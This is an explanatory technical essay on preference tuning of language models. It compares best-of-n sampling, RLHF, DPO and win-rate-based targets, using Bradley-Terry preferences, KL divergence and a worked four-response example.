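# Best-of-n or improvement over the initial model: choosing the target in preference tuning

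## What does preference tuning move a model toward?

Preference tuning shifts a language model that can already answer questions toward the answers that people, or another model used in their place, rate higher. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it among the methods developers apply after pretraining. The others are instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

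Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that these comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Unlike a demonstration, which provides a response to imitate, a comparison records only that one response beat another, so it leaves open how good a response training should aim for. The target could be the best of many samples from the model, or any response better than the one the model would have given before tuning.

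### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, then draws one response according to those probabilities. We write π(y | x) for the probability that a model π gives response y to prompt x, and π0 for the initial model, before preference tuning. Many papers call π0 the reference model.

Suppose the initial model, π0, gives only four responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, each a quarter of the time. Their rewards, which are numerical scores for quality, are 0, 1, 2 and 10. The mean reward under π0 is 3.25, and only D exceeds it.

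### Comparisons and the reward model

An annotator, either a person or a strong language model, reads two responses and picks one. The winner is the preferred response and the loser is the rejected response. Annotators often disagree: Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two earlier projects. A usable account of preferences therefore has to allow for upsets. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a reward r and sets

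P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)) = σ(r1 − r2)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give an even chance. In the example, C beats B in 73% of comparisons and A in 88%, and it beats D about once in 3,000.

The formula depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 100 to all four rewards would leave every preference unchanged, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that this shift may differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons can also establish that D is much better than C far more easily than they can establish how much better. If D's reward were 8, C would beat it about once in 400 comparisons instead of once in 3,000, and an annotator would have to judge that pair many hundreds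 of times to tell the two cases apart.

The Bradley-Terry model also restricts what preferences can look like. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give the case of A beating B with probability 0.6 and B beating C with probability 0.7. Under Bradley-Terry, A must then beat C with probability of about 0.778, but actual annotators' preferences may differ. In their experiments, assuming Bradley-Terry helped to estimate preferences on OpenAssistant, a dataset with an overall ranking of responses, but not on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has no such ranking.

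Since nobody observes r directly, developers estimate it. A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and response. Training adjusts it to minimise

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

averaged over the comparisons, which is the same as making the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. The score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, the quality that people actually care about, and tuning can raise the proxy while the true reward stalls or falls, a failure known as reward over-optimisation.

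### Measuring the change

KL divergence measures how far tuning has moved a model. For each response drawn from the tuned model π, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π0. The divergence, written KL(π‖π0), is the average of these logarithms, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two models agree. A model that always answered D would give that response four times its original probability, so its divergence would be log 4, or about 1.39 nats.

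Win rate measures whether tuning improved the model by how often a response sampled from the tuned model beats one sampled from the initial model for the same prompt. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prefer win rate to mean reward because preference judgments reveal the order of rewards but not their scale. (The Bradley-Terry model also recovers the gaps between rewards, but only by inferring them from how often the lower-reward response is preferred.) Zhang and Ranganath defend win rate more generally, proving that it is the only measure, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability, that respects both what annotators prefer and how often the model gives each response.

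With only four possible responses, ties are common, so we need a rule for counting them. Below, the response with the higher reward always wins, and when both models give the same response, each gets half a win, so the initial model scores 50% against itself. A model that always answered D would score 87.5%, because the initial model also answers D a quarter of the time. Gui and colleagues count a tie as a full win, which would raise that 87.5% to 100% here but makes almost no difference when there are billions of possible responses.

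### Reward with a penalty

The best-known recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), looks for the model that maximises

mean reward − β · KL(π‖π0)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. It works as an exchange rate: at β = 10, one nat of divergence has to earn ten units of reward.

Without the penalty, the optimum is a model that gives only the highest-reward response. Korbak and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward and perfect training would produce a model that answers D every time, and they argue that developers usually want to keep the original model's variety. Rafailov and colleagues add a more practical reason for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on.

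The objective has an exact solution, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same book, works through the steps. Both terms are averages over responses from π, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π0). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π0) − r/β, which is the same as the average of log[π / (π0 exp(r/β))]. The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z, repairs that. What remains is the KL divergence from π to this repaired distribution, minus log Z, which training cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is

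π⋆(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Preference tuning moves a model toward the initial model reweighted by exp(reward/β). *ExpBoN* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, derives the same exponential form from a fixed cap on KL divergence instead of a penalty. For the four responses, this formula gives the following:

| | Initial model | Solution at β = 10 | Solution at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
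| A (reward 0) | 25% | 16.5% | under 0.01% |
| B (reward 1) | 25% | 18.3% | 0.01% |
| C (reward 2) | 25% | 20.2% | 0.03% |
| D (reward 10) | 25% | 45.0% | 99.95% |
| Mean reward | 3.25 | 5.08 | 9.996 |
| KL divergence from π0 | 0 | 0.095 nats | 1.38 nats |
| Win rate over π0 | 50% | 60.9% | 87.5% |

The penalty barely affects the model at β = 1, but at β = 10 the model still gives A about one time in six. So how strongly the solution favours D depends on β as well as on the rewards, and we can't determine what β should be by comparing responses.

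### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula for π⋆ around, so that it expresses the reward through the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log[π⋆(y | x) / π0(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is Z, a sum over every possible response. It depends only on the prompt, though, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so Z cancels. Putting the model under training, π, in the place of π⋆ gives the loss for a preferred response yw and a rejected response yl:

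−log σ( β log[π(yw | x)/π0(yw | x)] − β log[π(yl | x)/π0(yl | x)] )

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The loss compares how much the preferred response's probability has changed from its value under π0 with how much the rejected response's probability has changed from its value under π0. The loss is lower when the first change exceeds the second by a larger amount.

Suppose an annotator prefers C to A. Before training, both ratios equal one, so their logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. In the β = 10 solution, the log-ratio is 0.2 higher for C than for A. Multiplying this difference by β gives 2, which is the reward margin between C and A, and the calculation doesn't involve D.

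Because the comparison is relative to π0, a low loss does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes the more likely one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines initial models that strongly favour the wrong response. If C is preferred but π0 gave A ten times the probability of C, the solution at β = 10 would still give A about eight times the probability of C, and even at β = 1 A would stay slightly ahead. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases, but the algebra does not support so strong a claim. With Bradley-Terry preferences and enough comparisons across all the responses, the DPO loss still has its minimum at π⋆, which itself ranks A above C. Their example does show that the solution the two methods share can keep the initial model's wrong ordering.

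### What "target" can mean

Writers on preference tuning use "target" for different things. Sometimes they mean the preferred response in one training example, which is C in the pair above. Sometimes they mean the target distribution, the full set of probabilities that a perfectly trained model would have, such as the β = 10 column of the table. It can also mean the criterion for scoring the finished model, usually win rate or mean reward.

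Even with only four responses, tuning can make a preferred response less likely. C is preferred to A in their pair, but the β = 10 solution gives C a probability of 20.2%, down from 25% at the start. This is consistent with the pair, which only compares C with A. A's probability falls further, so C still gains relative to A. D gains the probability that the other responses lose.

The target distribution and the criterion also differ. Always answering D gives the highest possible win rate, 87.5%. The optimal policy under the objective at β = 10 has a win rate of 60.9%, because the objective also penalizes moving away from the initial model.

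Korbak and colleagues recommend separating the choice of a target distribution from the task of approximating it, since a developer can fail at either. Zhang and Ranganath note that DPO has the same target distribution as RLHF, but that before training reaches that target, a lower DPO loss does not always mean a higher win rate. Their experiments suggest that the approximation deserves at least as much attention as the choice of target. They tuned a model of 2.8 billion parameters under many versions of the penalised objective, varying β, the transformation of the preference probability and the source of the preference estimates. No setting was consistently best. The training loss, which indicates how well the optimisation went, predicted the final win rate better than any of those design choices. They tested only one fairly small model on two datasets, but the results are a reason not to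 assume that a tuned model has reached the distribution its objective implies.

### Two answers for the four responses

Which of A, B, C and D should training favour, and by how much?

One possible target is the best response that sampling can find. In a procedure called best-of-n, a developer draws n responses from the initial model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The developer then trains the model to match the result of best-of-n in a single try. With enough draws, that result is D, and C matters only as the fallback when D isn't drawn. The choice of n determines how hard training pushes the model toward D.

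The other answer is that preference tuning moves a model toward any response better than the one the initial model would have given. If responses A to D are ranked from worst to best, a model that would have answered A can improve by giving B, C or D, while one that would have answered C can improve only by giving D. On this view, training succeeds when it replaces responses with better ones, even if they aren't the best available, and how far it moves the model depends on how large an improvement the developer asks for.

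The difference already matters when a developer builds the training pairs. Neither of two independent draws from π0 is D 56% of the time, so the data will ordinarily include pairs with C preferred and A rejected. A developer who wants improvement over the initial model can use such a pair unchanged, while one who wants the best of many samples would keep drawing until D appeared and use it as the preferred response instead of C.

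## What would a model that matched best-of-n produce?

Drawing n responses from the initial model and keeping the best one amounts to sampling from a new distribution. We can compute that distribution exactly from the initial model's probabilities and how the rewards rank the responses.

### The best-of-n distribution

In the four-response example, best-of-n returns C or something worse only when all n draws are C or worse, which happens with probability (3/4)^n. It returns B or something worse with probability (1/2)^n. Subtracting the second number from the first leaves the probability that it returns C itself. The same subtraction works for any response y:

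P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

F is the share of the initial model's responses to the prompt that score no higher than y, and F⁻ is the share that score lower. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula for any finite set of responses without tied rewards. With n = 2, it gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. With n = 4, D's probability rises to about 68% and A's falls to 1/256.

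A real language model has so many possible responses that each one is usually very unlikely. F and F⁻ are then almost equal, and we can use a single quantile, Q, for both. The difference between F^n and (F⁻)^n is roughly the slope of Q^n, which is nQ^(n−1), times the response's own probability:

P(best-of-n returns y) = n · Q^(n−1) · π0(y | x)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same expression for continuous rewards, where it is exact.

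Best-of-n therefore multiplies the original probability of each response by nQ^(n−1). With n = 4, the multiplier is 4 for the best response, 0.5 for the median response and close to zero for the worst. The multiplier exceeds one only above the 63rd percentile, and with n = 16 only above the 83rd, so a response can be better than most of the initial model's responses and still lose probability when the target is best-of-n.

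The multiplier depends only on a response's rank, so a developer can estimate it by sampling more responses and counting how many score lower. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate to evaluate best-of-n on commercial models that return text but not its probability.

### Ranks instead of rewards

Lowering D's reward from 10 to 3 leaves these numbers unchanged, because D still has the highest reward. But in the exp(reward/β) solution to the penalised objective, it reduces D's share at β = 1 from over 99.9% to about 64%.

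Ignoring the size of rewards is an advantage if a reward model ranks responses well but spaces them badly. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models to match best-of-n, points out that no increasing transformation of the reward affects the result. But ignoring size also throws away information that annotators can supply. Under Bradley-Terry, C would beat D in 27% of comparisons if D's reward were 3, but almost never if it were 10. A few dozen comparisons would tell those cases apart, but best-of-n treats them identically.

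Reweighting by exp(reward/β) changes the model a lot on prompts where rewards vary widely and very little where they are nearly equal. With continuous rewards, however, best-of-n produces the same win rate against the initial model and the same KL divergence from it on every prompt, because both depend only on n.

### Win rate and KL divergence

A response with quantile Q beats a random response from the initial model with probability Q. A model's win rate is therefore the average quantile of its responses. Quantiles under the initial model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so under best-of-n they have density nQ^(n−1), and their average is

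∫ Q · nQ^(n−1) dQ = n/(n + 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Beirami and colleagues offer a quicker way to see this. Draw n + 1 responses from the initial model, and assign n of them to best-of-n and the last to its opponent. The best of the n + 1 is equally likely to be any of them, so best-of-n has n chances in n + 1 of holding it.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the multiplier, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log Q. Under best-of-n the average of log Q is −1/n, so

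KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table compares these formulas with exact values for the four responses, counting ties as half a win.

| n | Win rate, formula | KL, formula | Win rate, four responses | KL, four responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.656 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.779 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 0.872 | 1.33 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 0.875 | 1.39 |

Returns diminish quickly as the number of draws grows. Going from 16 draws to 64 requires four times as much sampling and adds 1.34 nats of divergence, but raises the win rate by only 4.4 percentage points.

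Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound when responses are discrete. The initial model can be drawn as a line from 0 to 1 on which each response occupies a stretch as long as its probability, with D on the last quarter. The formula treats this line as continuous, so it includes shifts toward the upper end of D's stretch in the divergence, even though every point there represents the same response. Once best-of-n returns D almost every time, further draws can change little, so the true divergence levels off at 1.39 nats while the formula's value keeps growing.

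The size of this error depends on how likely the individual responses are. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For δ of one in a million and n = 16, that is less than 0.0005 nats. When a prompt has one dominant answer, δ is large and the bound no longer guarantees a small error. Using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they find that the formula is already quite inaccurate at around 20 draws for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore tend to make best-of-n look worse than it is, because they overstate its divergence.

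### The reward that best-of-n maximises

Best-of-n involves no penalty and no β, yet it solves the same kind of objective as RLHF. Its multiplier, nQ^(n−1), equals n · exp((n − 1) log Q). Setting this beside the general solution, exp(reward/β)/Z, gives

reward = log Q and β = 1/(n − 1)

Matching best-of-n means maximising the average log-quantile under a KL penalty. The penalty's strength, β, depends on n and is 1 for best-of-2 and 1/15 for best-of-16. Sessa and colleagues derive this equivalence, along with a correction for discrete responses that adds between 0 and log n/(n − 1) to the reward.

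Because of the logarithm, improving a bad response raises the reward more than improving a good one by the same number of percentiles. The logarithm climbs steeply near Q = 0 and flattens out near Q = 1, so moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward by 0.69, as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. Moving from the 98th to the 99th raises it by 0.01. The reward is at most zero and falls without limit as Q approaches 0.

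With n = 4, best-of-n raises the probability of the best response eightfold relative to the median response, and that of the median response 125,000-fold relative to one at the 1st percentile. Best-of-n therefore does more to suppress bad responses than to single out excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, together with the insensitivity to reward scale, makes it harder for training to exploit flaws in the reward model.

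### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

If log Q is the reward that best-of-n maximises, is it a good reward to choose? Gui and colleagues answer this by asking which model has the highest possible win rate at a given KL divergence from the initial model. Because win rate is the average of Q, the problem is the familiar penalised objective with Q itself as the reward. Its solution is

π(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(cQ) / Z

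where c is a positive number that rises with the divergence allowed. The optimal multiplier is an exponential function of the quantile, whereas the best-of-n multiplier is a power of it. The two curves have similar enough shapes that the choice hardly affects win rate. At the divergence of best-of-2, the optimum wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. At the divergence of best-of-4 the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%. The shortfall is largest at n = 2 and always stays under one percentage point.

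Randomising n removes most of the remaining gap between best-of-n and the optimum. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a version in which n follows a Poisson distribution, shifted so that there is always at least one draw. The multiplier for this version is (1 + μQ) · exp(μ(Q − 1)), where μ is the average number of extra draws. This is close to the optimal exponential, and the remaining difference in KL divergence is negligible.

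Other ways of selecting good samples do noticeably worse by this standard. Beirami and colleagues consider a procedure that keeps drawing until a response clears a fixed threshold. With the threshold at the median, it wins 75% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, while best-of-4 wins 80% of the time with 0.64 nats. But the threshold procedure needs only two draws on average, and best-of-2 wins only 66.7% of the time. A developer who cares more about limiting computation than KL divergence could reasonably prefer the threshold.

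The four responses show how the optimum, best-of-n and ordinary reward reweighting differ. Each model in the table below has a KL divergence of 0.59 nats. The "noisy" win rate uses Bradley-Terry probabilities to decide each comparison, so the response with the lower reward sometimes wins.

| | Best-of-4 | exp(cQ), c ≈ 5.0 | exp(reward/β), β ≈ 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0) | 0.4% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
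| B (reward 1) | 5.9% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| C (reward 2) | 25.4% | 20.5% | 9.9% |
| D (reward 10) | 68.4% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| Win rate | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.8% |
| Mean reward | 7.40 | 7.67 | 7.93 |
| Noisy win rate | 75.5% | 76.4% | 76.4% |

Reward reweighting gives D most often, but it also gives A about 15 times as often as best-of-4 does. It produces more of a response whose reward is far above the rest, but also more of the worst responses.

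### Does the ranking have to be correct?

Gui and colleagues assume that the response with the higher reward always wins, but annotators sometimes prefer the one with the lower reward. The last row of the table allows for this, and in this example reward reweighting then has a higher win rate than best-of-4 at the same divergence. The distances between rewards matter again because C's narrow advantage over B yields fewer wins than D's enormous advantage over C. The reversal is under one percentage point, but best-of-n is called "essentially optimal" because of a shortfall that is also under one point. Zhang and Ranganath extend the win-rate calculation to arbitrary preferences, but only for best-of-2.

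The reward model can also rank responses in the wrong order. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures this error by how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two responses from the initial model is better. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so it can multiply the effect of these disagreements by at most n. If the reward model is wrong about 1% of pairs, the true win rate is at least n/(n + 1) − n/100. This lower bound peaks at 81% when n = 9 and falls below 50% at n = 48. If the reward model is wrong about 10% of pairs, the lower bound is below 50% for every n.

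These are worst cases, and actual win rates may be much higher. Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method that only samples from the initial model and scores the samples can guarantee much more than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Choosing n well is difficult because the proxy reward can keep rising after quality has started to fall, as Schweisthal and colleagues found on a set of school mathematics problems.

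### Is win rate the right goal?

Win rate counts a narrow win and an overwhelming one equally. If the goal is mean reward, reweighting by exp(reward/β) is optimal, and best-of-n generally falls short of it. In the table, reweighting reaches a mean reward of 7.93 and best-of-n reaches 7.40. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a compromise that draws n responses and chooses among them at random, favouring higher rewards. As n grows, its output distribution approaches the reward-reweighted one, and the KL divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

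Sriraman and Block, like Gui and colleagues, defend win rate as the goal, and they question whether a true numerical reward exists when the only data are comparisons. They find best-of-n optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, whereas earlier theoretical work had found it suboptimal for mean reward.

Zhang and Ranganath's proof in favour of win rate is not decisive, because under Bradley-Terry one of the transformations it allows turns win rate into mean reward, up to a constant. Gui and colleagues themselves accept that win rate is unsuitable when rewards have an absolute scale. If D were a correct diagnosis and A, B and C were wrong ones, few developers would want a target that didn't depend on how much better D was than C.

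### Is KL divergence the right measure of unwanted change?

The theorem uses KL divergence to represent everything about the model that tuning should leave alone. Gui and colleagues doubt that it does this well. When they tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and a related loss, the versions that matched their own method's win rate gave responses up to nearly twice as long on average. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences in length. They add that two models at the same divergence can behave very differently, and that the divergence is hard to estimate from a limited number of samples.

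The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(π‖π0) averages over the tuned model's responses, so it increases little when the tuned model stops giving a response that the initial model gave. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) recommends KL(π0‖π) for fine-tuning because it averages over the initial model's responses, which makes it directly sensitive to lost capabilities.

Best-of-n looks much worse in this direction. With continuous rewards, its divergence is n − 1 − log n, or 1.6 nats for n = 4 and 12.2 nats for n = 16. The exp(cQ) model that matches best-of-16 on the usual divergence reaches only 5.7 nats here, with almost the same win rate. The difference arises because best-of-n almost never produces low-ranked responses. On the prompts a developer is tuning for, avoiding those responses is largely the goal, so a high divergence isn't necessarily a sign of damage.

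Damage is more likely to show up on prompts the theorem does not cover. *CANS* (2026), a paper on adjusting individual neurons, measures divergence on general-purpose prompts and finds that it is related to performance on other tasks, but treats it only as a proxy for preserved capabilities. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) examines 256 tuned variants of six models and counts how often their multiple-choice decisions changed on inputs that the tuning was not supposed to affect. Divergence on those inputs closely tracked the unwanted changes across training methods, but at the same average divergence, models tuned with DPO or with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed about 40% fewer decisions than models tuned on demonstrations.

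## What does improving on the initial model mean as a target?

Choosing n and a reward model fully determines the best-of-n target, but "better than the initial model" doesn't specify which of the initial model's responses a new response has to beat, or whether a response that already beats it should earn more reward for being even better. Developers can answer these questions in several ways, each with its own target distribution. The calculations below are ours except where we name a source. They assume that the response with the higher reward always wins, unless we mention noisy annotators.

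### Keeping the better of two draws

Suppose a developer draws two responses from π0, asks an annotator to pick one, and trains the model to imitate the winners. Without ties or annotator errors, this is best-of-2, so perhaps the most modest way to improve on the initial model is already a form of best-of-n.

Noisy annotators weaken the target. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a model trained perfectly on the winners has a win rate of

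0.5 + 2 · Var(p)

where p is a response's average chance of beating a draw from the initial model, and Var(p) is the variance of that chance across the initial model's responses. If the higher reward always wins, p is the quantile Q, whose variance is 1/12, and the formula gives 2/3, the win rate of best-of-2. For our four responses with Bradley-Terry annotators, p is 22% for A, 38% for B, 53% for C and 87% for D. The win rate is then 61.7%, compared with 65.6% when annotators make no mistakes. If the initial model's responses were all about equally good, the variance would be close to zero and training on the winners would achieve almost nothing. Zhang and Ranganath therefore suggest collecting more varied responses, or filtering them more strictly than one comparison does.

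The developer can also repeat the procedure, drawing each new pair from the latest model. Keeping the better of two draws from a best-of-2 model is the same as keeping the best of four draws from the original, so k rounds produce a best-of-2^k model. Each round's model beats its predecessor two thirds of the time, but after four rounds the model matches best-of-16 and beats the original 94% of the time.

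Similarly, small improvements accumulate in DPO when each round uses the latest model as its initial model. Every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β), so ten perfectly trained rounds at β = 10 produce the same model as one round at β = 1, which almost always answers D. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) proves that under Bradley-Terry preferences, the gap in mean reward between this model and the best response shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t over t rounds. The guarantee requires enough data in each round, because estimation errors add up.

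### Replacing each response with a better one

A more literal reading starts from the response the model would actually have given. The developer draws one response, keeps drawing until another beats it, and trains on the replacement. (An annotator could instead make a minimal revision to the original.) If the first response has quantile U, the replacement is equally likely to fall anywhere between U and 1. Averaging over all values of U gives the factor by which this target multiplies a response's original probability:

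∫ dU / (1 − U) = −log(1 − Q)

where the integral runs from 0 to Q. The win rate is 3/4, because the first response has an average quantile of 1/2 and the replacement lands on average halfway between it and the top. It isn't 100%, even though every replacement beats the response it replaced, because win rate compares the replacement with a fresh draw from the initial model.

The KL divergence is 1 − γ, or about 0.42 nats, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Best-of-3 has the same 75% win rate and a divergence of 0.43 nats, and the lowest possible divergence at that win rate is 0.41 nats. The three targets are therefore nearly identical in win rate and divergence.

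The two targets treat the extremes differently, though. Best-of-3 never makes a response more than three times as likely, whereas the replacement target multiplies its probability by −log(1 − Q), which has no upper bound. This factor is 4.6 at the 99th percentile and 9.2 at the 99.99th. The top 1% of the initial model's responses make up 5.6% of the output under the replacement target, compared with 3.0% under best-of-3. Poor responses are also more common under the replacement target. A response at the 10th percentile keeps about 11% of its original probability, compared with 3% under best-of-3, because a terrible first response can be replaced by a better one that is still bad.

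The lack of an upper bound on how much more likely a response can become matters if the reward model misjudges the responses it scores highest. Sriraman and Block's guarantee for best-of-n relies on such a bound. But responses that become more than ten times as likely make up only about 0.05% of the output, which reduces the practical danger.

A developer also could not carry out the procedure exactly. Beating a response at quantile U takes 1/(1 − U) draws on average, and the average of that number over all U is infinite. Limiting the number of retries, and keeping the original response if they all fail, restores an upper bound on how much more likely any response can become. With one retry, the procedure is again best-of-2. With ten, no response becomes more than 3.9 times as likely as under the initial model, and with 100 the bound is 6.2.

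### Maximising the win rate

The developer could also skip individual replacements and ask for the highest win rate over the initial model that a KL limit allows. This is the problem that Gui and colleagues solved, with the exp(cQ) target that best-of-n nearly matches. Their solution has a win rate of

1/(1 − exp(−c)) − 1/c

which is 58% at c = 1, 81% at c = 5 and 99% at c = 100. The corresponding divergences are 0.04, 0.65 and 3.6 nats.

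As the developer relaxes the limit, c grows and the model concentrates on the top response. In the four-response example, D has a probability of 99.3% at c = 20, and with no limit the model always answers D. By then the tuned model beats the initial model almost every time their responses differ, but the objective still rewards moving from the 99th percentile to the 100th, because that would add a percentage point to the win rate.

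Zhang and Ranganath show that under Bradley-Terry preferences, the same solution maximises the win rate against every possible opponent, so using the initial model as the opponent does not make a target modest. Best-of-n with a large n and win-rate maximisation with a loose KL limit both move toward the best response. How cautious or ambitious a target is depends on how far the developer lets the model move from the initial model and how much extra reward an already good response earns for further improvement.

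### Rewarding improvement up to a reference level

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose a reward that almost stops rising once a response is good enough. They call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference response for the same prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's reward. Their target is the distribution of the initial model's responses given that the response is good, which means multiplying each original probability by σ(r − r_ref) and rescaling. The penalised objective multiplies it by exp(reward/β), so at β = 1 the two agree if the developer replaces the reward with

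log σ(r − r_ref)

At β = 1, a developer could sample from this target without training, by drawing responses from the initial model until a noisy annotator preferred one to the reference. At β = 1/2, the response would have to win two independent comparisons.

Well below the reference level, the transformed reward is almost equal to r − r_ref, so each extra point of the original reward adds almost a full point. Well above the reference level, the transformed reward flattens out just below zero. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, tuning multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by 10 with the ordinary reward, but by only 1.01 with the transformed reward. They doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish two such responses.

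The table below applies the four definitions to our four responses, using C as the reference for the log-sigmoid reward. For the replacement target, the model keeps D if its first draw is D.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two draws | 6.3% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 43.8% | 65.6% | 0.17 |
| Log-sigmoid reward, β = 1 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 26.5% | 53.0% | 69.0% | 0.25 |
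| Replacement by a better response | 0% | 8.3% | 20.8% | 70.8% | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| Highest win rate at 0.59 nats | 1.7% | 5.8% | 20.5% | 72.0% | 78.2% | 0.59 |

Replacement looks more like best-of-4 than best-of-3 here. With so few responses, requiring a strictly better one is more demanding because repeats of the first draw don't count.

At β = 1, D has a probability of 99.95% under the ordinary reward and 53% under the log-sigmoid reward. Raising D's reward from 10 to 100 would barely change the 53%, because D already beats C almost every time. The log-sigmoid reward still increases with r, so without a KL penalty the model would learn to always answer D. But a fifth response with a reward of 12 would be only 3% more likely than D under the log-sigmoid reward, even at β = 0.01, while the ordinary reward would make it seven times as likely at β = 1.

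The reference level has to be set for each prompt, because comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant that can differ between prompts. If the level is too low, the transformed reward flattens while responses are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals as the reference. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the initial model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards. The target is therefore a response better than most of the initial model's, but not necessarily the best one.

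The experiments used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to tune a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model at several strengths of the KL penalty. The transformed reward produced higher win rates than the ordinary reward at every level of KL divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. At matched divergence, the models tuned on the transformed reward gave fewer responses with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. They also formatted answers as lists and told users to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward model overvalued. Subtracting the reference reward without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made the results worse.

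One of the two evaluators was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller model's errors. It also counted a helpful response as a win only if the response exceeded the initial model's 85th percentile, the level the transformation is designed to reach. But the transformed reward also did better when the other evaluator, a larger PaLM 2 model, made ordinary comparisons with the initial model's responses, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole result.

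A reference level also changes what improvement means when a developer cares about two properties. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties with one that does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The ordinary rewards have the same total for both responses, so tuning would not favour either. Adding the transformed rewards amounts to multiplying the probabilities of being good on each property, and this product is 1.8 times as high for the balanced response. The calculation assumes that annotators judge the two properties independently. With a single reward, the transformation cannot affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. With two rewards, it can change which response ranks first, and in their experiments it increased the share of best-of-n responses that beat the initial model's median on both helpfulness and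 harmlessness.

### Is win rate the only valid measure?

Zhang and Ranganath would judge all these targets by win rate. When there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have only one response, they require the model's score to rise with the probability that its response wins. They also require that if a model behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time, its score is the average of their scores with those weights. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents. Any model is a mixture of models that each give a single response, so under these conditions the score must be an average of the win probabilities, or of an increasing function of them.

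The averaging condition excludes some measures that developers use, such as a model's accuracy at ranking a fixed set of pairs, because a model may rank two responses correctly and almost never produce either. It also excludes any credit for variety. If two models with equal scores each give a single response, a model that alternates between those two responses scores no higher than either. A developer who values a range of answers has to express that separately, for instance through the KL penalty.

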